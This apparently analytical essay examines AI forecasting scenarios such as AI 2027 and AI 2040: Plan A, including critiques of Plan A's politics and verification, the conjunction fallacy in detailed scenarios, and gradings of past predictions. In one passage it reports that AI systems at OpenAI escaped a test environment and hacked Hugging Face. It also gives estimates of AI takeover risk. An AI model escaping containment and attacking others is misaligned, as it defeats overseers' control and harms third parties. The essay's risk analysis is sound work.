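The authors documented one clear case of backward reasoning. They wanted the US and China in the scenario to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. While writing, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and much of this technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. Writing the scenario also changed which policies they thought governments should pursue now.

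As with the audit timetable, the authors went back to an earlier date because a condition was missing. They wrote that an agreement would be "much more difficult" without the technology, so the technology is helpful but not strictly necessary.

The published scenario depends on it less at the start. In Hamamoto's description of the deal's first year, owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, analysts compare the lists, and inspectors visit. Existing data centres get devices that confirm nobody is training a new model. A complete pause is simpler to check than a rule that allows some training, so more precise methods can come later. The authors' one-page summary from September 2026 follows the same order: find the chips, pause training, and develop better verification during the pause.

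If the verification technology takes one to two years, a deal in 2029 requires work on it to start by 2027 or 2028. But Hamamoto reports that in September 2026 Kokotajlo saw about a 50 percent chance that AI would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028, and the project's November forecasts had even shorter timelines. The deal in the story could therefore easily come too late, which is a reason for governments to start funding the technology now.

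Kokotajlo also regrets the order of events. Almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China, and he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first. That may be easier, since many Americans want regulation whatever China does. China may also be more willing to join a system that already works. Regulating US companies would also slow China down, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. In August 2026 the project published tentative proposals for domestic rules, including a temporary pause and a minimum share of computing power reserved for serving customers.

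### The authors' own odds

In an interview recorded in late July 2026, which Rodriguez and Cox introduce, the authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent. Hamamoto cites a range of 3 to 15 percent from a supplement that compares the main US options. The time and safety columns below show Lifland's medians, assuming the US attempts each plan starting in early 2029. The last column shows the range across five authors.

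| Plan | What happens | From Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that this plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
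| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland calls these rough guesses and is confident only that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The authors also describe a Plan S, an indefinite halt to more capable AI, and think it might be better than Plan A. They still prefer Plan A, mainly because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so. The choice between them depends on how long a deal can last and how hard it is to make superintelligence safe.

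In July 2026, AI systems at OpenAI got out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the host of the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo then raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered that of Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. He also sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens, which puts the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe at about 15 percent (0.18 × 0.85).

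A recommendation can be worth making despite low odds, because people may follow good advice even when nobody expected them to. But the low odds make it important to know what happens if governments try Plan A and fail. An attempt that ended in strict domestic regulation would still be better than Plan D. But if a deal collapsed after several years of building data centres and the destruction scheme failed, the race would resume at a much faster pace than before.

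### Political will and the bargain

A reader of the announcement argued that the scenario depends on unstated political assumptions, namely that by 2028 American leaders will accept that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. The reader thinks most politicians see AI and China as unrelated issues. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, likewise called much of the plan politically naive.

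*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) argues that China would have a strong motive, because its present position is terrible and will look worse as American AI improves. It compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which events soon overtook but which the Allies still needed. It also points to a separate list of assumptions. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi answers the claim that Plan A will never happen with "Not with that attitude" and tells critics to find an alternative.

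These replies reasonably defend making a recommendation, but they don't answer Friedman's objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. In Plan A, China accepts the deal because it gains access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that these concessions are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to contain China.

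Plan A stipulates American consent, which is probably the most important weakness in its construction. Concessions to China therefore meet no political opposition in the US, and this makes it fairly easy to write a believable Chinese acceptance. As a result, the scenario doesn't show that any single set of terms would be acceptable to both governments. A tabletop exercise could test this by requiring the American team to persuade Congress.

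A commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread on the forum LessWrong raised a similar problem on the Chinese side. AI 2040: Plan A distinguishes the interests of the president, Congress and the heads of AI companies, but treats China as one actor. A deal could make ordinary Chinese people far richer while weakening the leaders who must sign it. One reply was that those leaders would be in more danger if the US reached superintelligence first. That gives them a reason to want some deal, though not necessarily one that makes their country's AI research public.

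### The missing takeover of the companies

The reader who questioned the political assumptions also wondered why the US government never takes over the AI companies. The government has the legal means in the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, and the companies are unpopular. The reader doubted that a government that thought superintelligence dangerous enough to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands.

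Krier had almost the opposite complaint, that Plan A amounts to nationalisation in practice. The authors answer that the companies stay private, that the president can already take control of one under the Defense Production Act, and that publishing the research would make such power harder to abuse. This addresses Krier's complaint, but readers may still wonder why the government wouldn't take over the companies, since the authors confirm that it could.

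In the Plan B branch, as Hamamoto describes it, the president merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the leading laboratories into one project under presidential control. Kokotajlo regards such a concentration of power as one of the main dangers of AI. In Plan A, the temptation to take such control never becomes a problem because the government always chooses well. A harder test of the plan would be whether China would still sign an agreement if a president nationalised the companies in 2028.

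### Advances outside the large data centres

Inspectors cannot detect new training methods by counting chips. One commenter on LessWrong expects researchers to find a method so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controls on large data centres would then be useless, and since Plan A makes research public, everyone would have the method. The commenter would restrict what AI researchers may publish, as the US has done with military radar.

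An author replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to the idea if the political will existed and someone could reduce the harm. Another participant warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other noticing.

Plan A also predicts that publishing research will slow the search for new methods, since a company gains less from a discovery its rivals can copy. It favours progress that comes mainly from more chips, because governments can shut down a data centre but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. According to a commenter in the thread, Dean has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

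A reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs that need far less computing power than the leading models have been rare. The reply's author would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to find them under Plan A.

There is arguably such a reason, because after 2035 the world of Plan A has vast numbers of AI systems as good as the best human researchers. Regulators watch what these AIs do, but published results would give people outside the regulated system a much better starting point than they have today. The plan also lasts a long time, so even a 1 percent annual chance of such a breakthrough would add up to about 10 percent over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040.

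Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a related danger, that banned algorithms would pile up during the slowdown. Companies publish new algorithms, regulators ban the ones they consider too dangerous, and anyone who breaks the deal could use all the banned ones almost immediately. Forethought thinks a secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week. Plan A's main safeguard, destroying data centres, would remove the extra chips but not the algorithms.

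### Whether the story would hold up

Krier also objects to the format. He thinks it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that a detailed story mixes what the authors predict with what they want. The authors concede they could have separated the two more clearly. But they say making such a scenario coherent is very hard, and that they often had to drop ideas they liked because they conflicted with other parts of the plan.

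The need for consistency eliminated some ideas that an abstract list of proposals might have kept. But when two ideas conflicted, the authors chose which one to drop, and they could always keep the one that favoured success.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is deliberately vague about how countries would regulate AI together. In a response to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of its writers explains that the team debated how much structure to specify and decided to let governments handle most disputes case by case. It is reasonable to leave out details that don't affect whether the plan succeeds, but the structure of joint regulation might affect that.

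A commenter on LessWrong tested it by writing a short scenario in which an Indian company finds a way to make its AI subtly smarter and publishes too little for anyone to reproduce it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time the regulator raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, signs emerge that the method makes AI more deceptive, and the president has to find time between other crises to persuade a group of elderly world leaders to give up the method.

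The commenter thinks regulation of this kind could slow progress by at most a factor of two, and would rather see governments dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One of Plan A's authors had already replied that dismantling them might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A, but might gain a large advantage in a world that had stopped making advanced chips.

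## How probable a detailed scenario is

Every event in a scenario could turn out differently. Plan A requires the US to propose a deal, China to accept it and inspectors to find nearly all the chips, so the whole story can't be more probable than the least probable of these events. Each further event lowers the probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged. Yet people, including professional forecasters, often find a story more believable when it has more detail.

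### Multiplying the steps

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second if the first happens:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \leq P(A)$$

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each 90 percent likely regardless of whether the others happen. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. An author who checks the steps one at a time will find each one convincing, even though at least one of them probably won't happen.

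The steps of a real scenario usually share causes. Suppose AI research is easy to automate in half of all possible worlds, and each step is 98 percent likely there. In the other half it is hard, and each step is 82 percent likely. The average step is still 90 percent likely, but the chance of all ten is now

$$\frac{0.98^{10} + 0.82^{10}}{2} \approx \frac{0.817 + 0.137}{2} \approx 0.48$$

Shared causes can also make a scenario less likely, for example if two steps need the same computing power. In all the cases below, the average step is 90 percent likely:

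| How the ten steps are related | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| One cause decides all of them | 90% |
| 100% likely in half of worlds, 80% in the other half | 55% |
| 98% likely in half of worlds, 82% in the other half | 48% |
| Independent | 35% |
| Exactly one always fails, and each is equally likely to be the one | 0% |

Multiplying the separate probabilities is therefore only a starting point. The author should estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, because the earlier steps are evidence about the later ones. In the 98 and 82 percent case, seeing the first five steps happen makes it more likely that research is easy to automate. The chance that the other five all happen is then about 75 percent, compared with 59 percent if the steps were independent.

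Exact dates reduce a scenario's probability much faster than events do. If an author has a 30 percent chance of getting the month right for each of ten independent events, the chance of getting all ten right is about six in a million.

### Why added detail persuades

The best-known experiments on how people judge the probability of detailed descriptions are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one, they told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. When asked which was more probable, 85 percent of the students chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people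 make it because they judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how many possibilities it covers.

They also tested scenarios in 1982, when they asked 245 students and 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul about events in the following year. Most of the conference participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some respondents estimated the probability of an outcome, and others estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

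| Who estimated | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

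The figures are geometric means. Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, even though relations could have broken down for many other reasons.

Much of the error seems to come from the causal link between the events. In another of these experiments, 58 percent of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29 percent made the corresponding error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the two occurring together. Scenario writers supply causes throughout because they are trying to write a story in which events follow from one another.

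The forecasters' answers can be read more charitably. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the mention of Poland may have reminded some of them of a danger they had overlooked. If so, the mistake was the low estimate from those who saw the outcome alone. A scenario can reasonably raise a reader's estimate of an outcome by showing a new way for it to happen, but the outcome can't be more likely to happen in that one way than to happen at all.

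The chance that a plan will fail is hard to judge for a related reason. A plan with ten independent steps, each 90 percent likely to succeed, has a 65 percent chance of failing, but it can fail in ten ways, and each is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A careful plan's success is therefore easier to picture as a convincing story than its failure.

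### How well the fallacy replicates

Critics argued that people misunderstood the words "and" and "probability", and that the error would disappear if researchers asked about numbers of people instead. Kahneman and one of these critics, Ralph Hertwig, tested this together in experiments that Mellers (2001) arbitrated, and the results were mixed.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. Those asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers gave an average of 9.9, while those asked about bank tellers who were also feminists gave 18.8. The effect seems to depend on the case, since it did not appear for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. The average was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans who were also artists.

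The form of the question also affects how often people make the error. *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) cites one study in which 70 percent of people made it when rating probabilities from 0 to 100, and another in which only 22 percent did when counting people out of 100. In the paper's third study, with 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced errors in judgements about people but not in a poker-chip game.

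These later tests used character sketches and games, so they are only indirect evidence about political or technological scenarios. They suggest that a scenario's author should ask "In how many of 100 futures would this happen?", then "In how many of those would the next thing happen too?" Someone who answers in this order can't give the longer story a higher number than the shorter one.

### Imagining futures and believing in them

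Even a story without supporting argument can change what people expect. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but didn't change their predictions of the team's results. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event were no more affected than those who only imagined it.

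Many scenario planners would reply that they guard against this by presenting several futures. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested that defence on political experts in research published in 2005. One question, asked around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, was whether Canada would break up. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1.0, as they should. The experts then considered many narrower scenarios, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. Their probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average.

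The exercise did the most harm to the judgment of people who normally forecast best. Tetlock called experts who combine many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. According to Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected, while hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them.

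Scaling the numbers back down to a total of 1.0 did not restore the foxes' accuracy, and their forecasts were then only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'. In an invented example, an expert begins with an 80 percent chance that Canada stays together and a 20 percent chance that it breaks up. After imagining several vivid break-ups, the expert raises the chance of a break-up to 80 percent but lowers the chance of staying together only to 78 percent. Scaling these to total 100 percent gives about a 49 percent chance of staying together and a 51 percent chance of a break-up, which is still more than double the original 20 percent.

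Training can apparently prevent some of this. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios. The training taught them to consider more futures, but also warned them against overpredicting change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than one. They forecast better than people with no training. A third group, trained to look up how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, did better still. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the result may not carry over to scenarios that cover ten years.

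Business experts reacted to scenarios differently from Tetlock's experts. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2017) reports three field experiments in which using several scenarios neither raised nor lowered the experts' confidence overall. Their opinion of an investment changed according to how well it did in a given scenario. Reading only AI 2027 could easily shift someone's opinion in the same way, and a different scenario might have shifted it in the opposite direction.

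### The most likely path and the median date

Stories written one period at a time can also move too fast. Suppose a scenario has eight consecutive steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking three months, a 25 percent chance of taking six and a 15 percent chance of taking twelve. A writer who always picks the most likely duration produces a story that lasts 24 months.

That story is the most likely single sequence of durations, but it is also the fastest possible one, and its probability is only 0.6⁸, or about 1.7 percent. The median length is 39 months, so the story ends 15 months before the median date even though the writer made no mistake at any step.

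This happens because a step that should take three months can finish at most three months early, but a lawsuit, a failed training run or a shortage of electricity can delay it by a year. Like other surprises, such delays are never the most likely next step. Using a model to build a scenario doesn't guarantee that it will include surprises. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) describes a comparison of 22 scenario studies in which none of the model-based exercises included one. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a modified planning method made people expect surprises more.

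In 2025, critics argued that AI 2027 ran too fast for this reason. On 22 November, its authors added a note to *AI 2027* to clarify that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year, not their median. Invented numbers show how far apart the two can be:

| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
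| 2030 | 8% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | 100% |

Here 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but the median is 2030. A government that prepared only for 2027 would have a 76 percent chance of being early, and preparing only for 2030 would leave it with a 49 percent chance of being late.

The criticism is right about the method but only partly applies to AI 2027. The year came from Kokotajlo's earlier median, not from writing step by step, and AI 2027 describes the pace of events during 2027 as roughly its authors' median guess. The scenario therefore combines a year that had become modal with a pace meant to be the median, which few readers would gather from the title.

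Other errors can outweigh this one. A writer who leaves out delays may also leave out a feedback loop that speeds everything up. The AI Futures Project's later model partly did this when it underestimated how much AI would accelerate research by November 2026.

### A scenario as one of a family

The usual defence of writing a detailed scenario, even if its exact events are almost certain not to happen, is that it stands for a family of futures that share its important features and differ in the rest. AI 2027 describes itself as one of many possible futures. The value of its warning about a race does not depend on China stealing an American model in a particular month.

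A family of scenarios that follow the same overall course can be far more probable than a single detailed story within it. Suppose a story has five independent steps, each 60 percent likely to happen exactly as written. The chance of all five is about 8 percent. If each step is 90 percent likely to happen either as written or in some other way with the same effect, the chance rises to about 59 percent. For example, a step in which China gets a similar model might happen through theft, copying published research or hiring the right people, and the race would continue in each case.

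How much the defence achieves depends on how wide the family is. One forecaster might give these chances:

| What the futures share | Chance |
|---|---|
| Every event in the story, in the stated month | Practically zero |
| AI takes over AI research in 2027, and people later lose control of it | 5% |
| The same, but AI takes over the research at any time up to 2032 | 15% |
| People lose control of AI at some point, for any reason | 25% |

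The last family is the most probable, but it is also the least useful because it gives no reason to act this year rather than in 2050. An author who hasn't chosen a family in advance can also switch between them, taking credit for the details that come true and defending only the broadest version when other details turn out to be wrong.

The second defence is that concrete steps make disagreement more productive. "AI could soon become dangerous" gives a critic little to argue with. A critic given a list of steps can dispute one of them, as Tadepalli did with the step from AI research to expertise in every field. If ten independent steps each have a 90 percent chance, the whole story has a 35 percent chance. A critic who puts one step at 30 percent instead lowers that to 12 percent, and both sides know what evidence would settle the matter. AI 2027 invited this kind of response with planned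 prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

An objection to one step refutes a whole family of scenarios only if they all depend on that step. Showing that the theft in AI 2027 could not happen as described would refute only a replaceable detail, but showing that automating AI research would barely speed up that research would refute the whole family.

### Publishing the odds with the story

Authors can make this clear by labeling each step with its role. Below is an example for the audit end-state, again with invented numbers. Each chance is conditional on the required steps above it having happened.

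| Step | Part in the scenario | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| In 2029, hackers use an unaudited model to shut down a port | Illustration | Not needed |
| The US, the EU and China all require independent audits | Stipulated | None given |
| Researchers develop reliable test methods in time | Carries the conclusion | 50% |
| Governments hire and accredit enough auditors | Carries the conclusion | 80% |
| Developers submit every large run, including military ones | Carries the conclusion | 70% |

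The three estimates multiply to 28 percent, which is the chance of success if the three governments pass the laws. A reader who thinks the laws have a 20 percent chance of passing can calculate that the end-state has about a 6 percent chance. Without the "stipulated" label, the same reader might mistake 28 percent for the forecast. The AI Futures Project likewise gave separate odds for Plan A's adoption and its success.

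The author should also define the family before anyone knows what happened, and state a probability for it. For the audits, the family could include any legal basis and any kind of auditor, but exclude a world in which military laboratories are exempt.

At least one rival scenario should start from the same present and reach a different conclusion. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues describe experiments in which thinking of reasons against a favoured view changed people's confidence more than thinking of reasons for it. They note that people may not look for reasons against a view unless prompted. A rival to the audit scenario might have the laws pass and the test methods fail. The rival needs about as much detail as the original, since a one-paragraph rival to a 90-page story will seem improbable merely because it has so little detail.

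Two vivid scenarios can still lead an author to neglect other possibilities, as happened with the forecasters Tetlock called foxes. As a simple precaution, the author can write down the probability that neither family of scenarios happens before starting on either story. If that estimate was 60 percent at the start and has fallen to 20 percent by the end, the author should be able to name the evidence that changed it.

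## How past scenarios compare with what happened

Once the dates in a scenario have passed, readers can compare it with events. A forward scenario makes dated claims, so each one turns out right, wrong, early or late. A backcast makes conditional claims. The audit timetable, for example, implies that auditors can't check every large training run in 2035 if nobody has begun work on test methods by the end of 2028. Events test such claims only in some cases:

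| | The end-state arrives | The end-state does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **People take all the steps** | Supports the path, though something else may have caused the result | Refutes any claim that the steps are enough |
| **People skip a step** | Refutes the claim that the step was necessary | Hardly tests the path |

Most backcasts from desired futures fall in the bottom right cell. If no government ever requires AI audits, that won't refute the audit backcast, just as Plan A won't be refuted if no American president offers China a deal. Readers can still check parts of a backcast. For example, if it allows three years for developing reliable test methods and researchers develop them in one, that estimate was wrong.

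### The gradings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal and contains many dates and numbers, so it is fair to grade it on these. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, published a first grading in February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It expresses each result as a pace. If progress that takes eight months in the scenario takes 12 months in reality, the pace is 8/12, or 67 percent.

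Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions. Seven were about computing power, so they combined the results within each category before combining the categories. This gave a pace of 58 to 66 percent, which they summarised as about 65. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. They had good reason to prefer the lower figure, because computing power is an input and people mainly disagree about what AI can do with it.

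| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

METR's time horizon for coding was on schedule or well behind, depending on which version of the scenario's forecast is used. It grew at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the scenario's model, but at 66 percent of the pace in the published curve, which contained an error.

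The lowest score, 17 percent, was for AI's uplift to software research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author explained that this came mostly from a changed estimate of where uplift had started. For example, if the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 and it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.25, the actual gain is two-thirds of the predicted gain. But the score is measured from the scenario's starting point, and 1.25 is only 0.05 above that, which is 17 percent of the predicted 0.3.

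In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, and used 75 percent for their own forecasts. Progress may have sped up, but this estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the AI Futures Project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench, and the late-2025 computing predictions.

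The biggest numerical error in August was about public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey the authors used. They also counted the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 as a miss, because there was no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects and given them priority for computing power. But they were nearly right about the technology, having expected Chinese models to be about six months behind the best American ones when the gap was about seven.

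Three months later, uplift no longer looked slow. Using METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of the reversal may be real, but METR's estimate had a wide range, and the earlier figures were largely guesses too.

Johannes Haus, a consultant with no connection to the authors, also grades the scenario in a tracker that listed 53 predictions in April 2026. Haus rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead and ten as on track, which together make 27, or 51 percent. Four were behind, and the other 22 were "emerging" or not yet testable. Without those 22, the share rises to 87 percent. Haus collects the evidence with AI agents and uses the authors' own gradings as a reference point, so the tracker is not a fully independent check.

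Haus noticed that predictions about security risks tended to come true early, while those about general capability ran late. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI in the scenario could have done so.

Journalists at MIT Technology Review made their own comparison in December 2026. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026) reports that they found the scenario largely right about revenue, AI's electricity use, data centre spending, and coding and hacking skills, but weaker on AI's effects on society. By then, Haus's tracker had grown to 66 hypotheses. Until a few weeks earlier, Haus had estimated the pace at about 70 percent.

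The sharpest disagreement is about whether these are the right measures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the tasks AI could do in AI 2027 were 111 times as long as those it could do inside OpenAI, and 114 times as long as those it could do inside Google. A 111-fold gap is almost seven doublings, so at one doubling every four months, AI's performance on real work would be more than two years behind the scenario.

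Real work is messier than METR's test tasks, so both sets of figures could be correct. The scenario's trend was based on the test tasks, and on that measure its forecast did fairly well. But the scenario depends on AI doing real research, so Naam's objection is important. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against it, since AI could hardly speed up a company's progress so much without being useful in its daily work.

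### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, published in August 2021, has had longer to go wrong. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists 35 predictions for the first three years and grades each one. (The published totals contain an addition error, which the table corrects.)

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
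| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader also rated the difficulty of each prediction, from 1 for something already well known to 5 for something no trend suggested. All the wrong predictions scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo's errors came from taking risks. One of the most impressive correct predictions was that companies would earn back the cost of training a model within about a year. The grading took roughly an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, commented on them. It is a reasonable first check, but another grader could easily grade a few predictions differently.

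The main assessment of the essay's predictions for 2025 and 2026 is Kokotajlo's own, from an interview early in 2026 in which Collier (2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*) went through the essay with him year by year. Kokotajlo had predicted that in 2025 companies would lose interest in ever-bigger models and work instead on what he called "bureaucracies", in which several copies of a model take notes, call on one another and check the results. Developers now call these agent frameworks. He was right that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026 and that AI would not noticeably add to economic growth by then, but his figure of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users was too low.

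Kokotajlo's largest miss was about propaganda. In his essay, AI-driven persuasion and censorship split the internet until American liberals and conservatives use separate technology. Some of this happened on a small scale, but Kokotajlo accepts that he was probably wrong overall. He adds that nobody outside the platforms can measure the effect well. He also expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse.

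Kokotajlo was right that capable agents would arrive in 2025, but he expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used coding, mathematics and web research problems instead. He also imagined assistants that would play video games with their users. He now says he should have roughly estimated the cost and revenue first, because processing the images is expensive and the feature would earn little.

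Both of his scenarios were therefore more accurate about technology than about society. One likely reason is that computing power and test scores follow measured trends, while the responses of governments and political movements do not.

### How other forecasters did

A scenario's accuracy is easier to judge alongside other forecasts for the same period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, made predictions for the end of 2025.

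| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

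Like AI 2027, the survey respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. AI 2027 was much more accurate on revenue, but it was written a few months later, with newer figures. The survey gave respondents a combined revenue figure that was already out of date. Correcting it would not have made the forecast accurate, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew almost fivefold.

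People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted AI test scores about as accurately as people who expected this later, so one year of scores did little to show which group was right about the longer term. Similarly, AI 2027's short-term accuracy is weak evidence about its most important claims, which concern what happens after AI automates research.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have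 done well.

AI progressed in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems.

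Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, though even it underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Comparing the scenario with other people's medians is slightly unfair to its authors, whose own medians were later than 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics.

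These results don't show that writing scenarios makes people better forecasters. AI advanced quickly in this period, so anyone who expected rapid progress did well, whatever method they used. If progress had stalled in 2025, the superforecasters would probably have come first. The correct predictions are also closely related, because more capable AI raises test scores, revenue and hacking ability together, so a dozen of them are much weaker evidence than a dozen about unrelated things.

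### Two records from energy and the environment

Older scenarios can be checked against decades of data. In the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972, industrial output falls during the first half of the twenty-first century and population falls later. Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, checked three of the book's runs against data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted the data better than either the run with much better technology or the run in which society deliberately stabilises.

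Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the comparison with newer data and a later version of the model. The data now most closely matched a run with twice the natural resources, which still ends in collapse, and a run with rapid technical progress, which ends in a milder decline.

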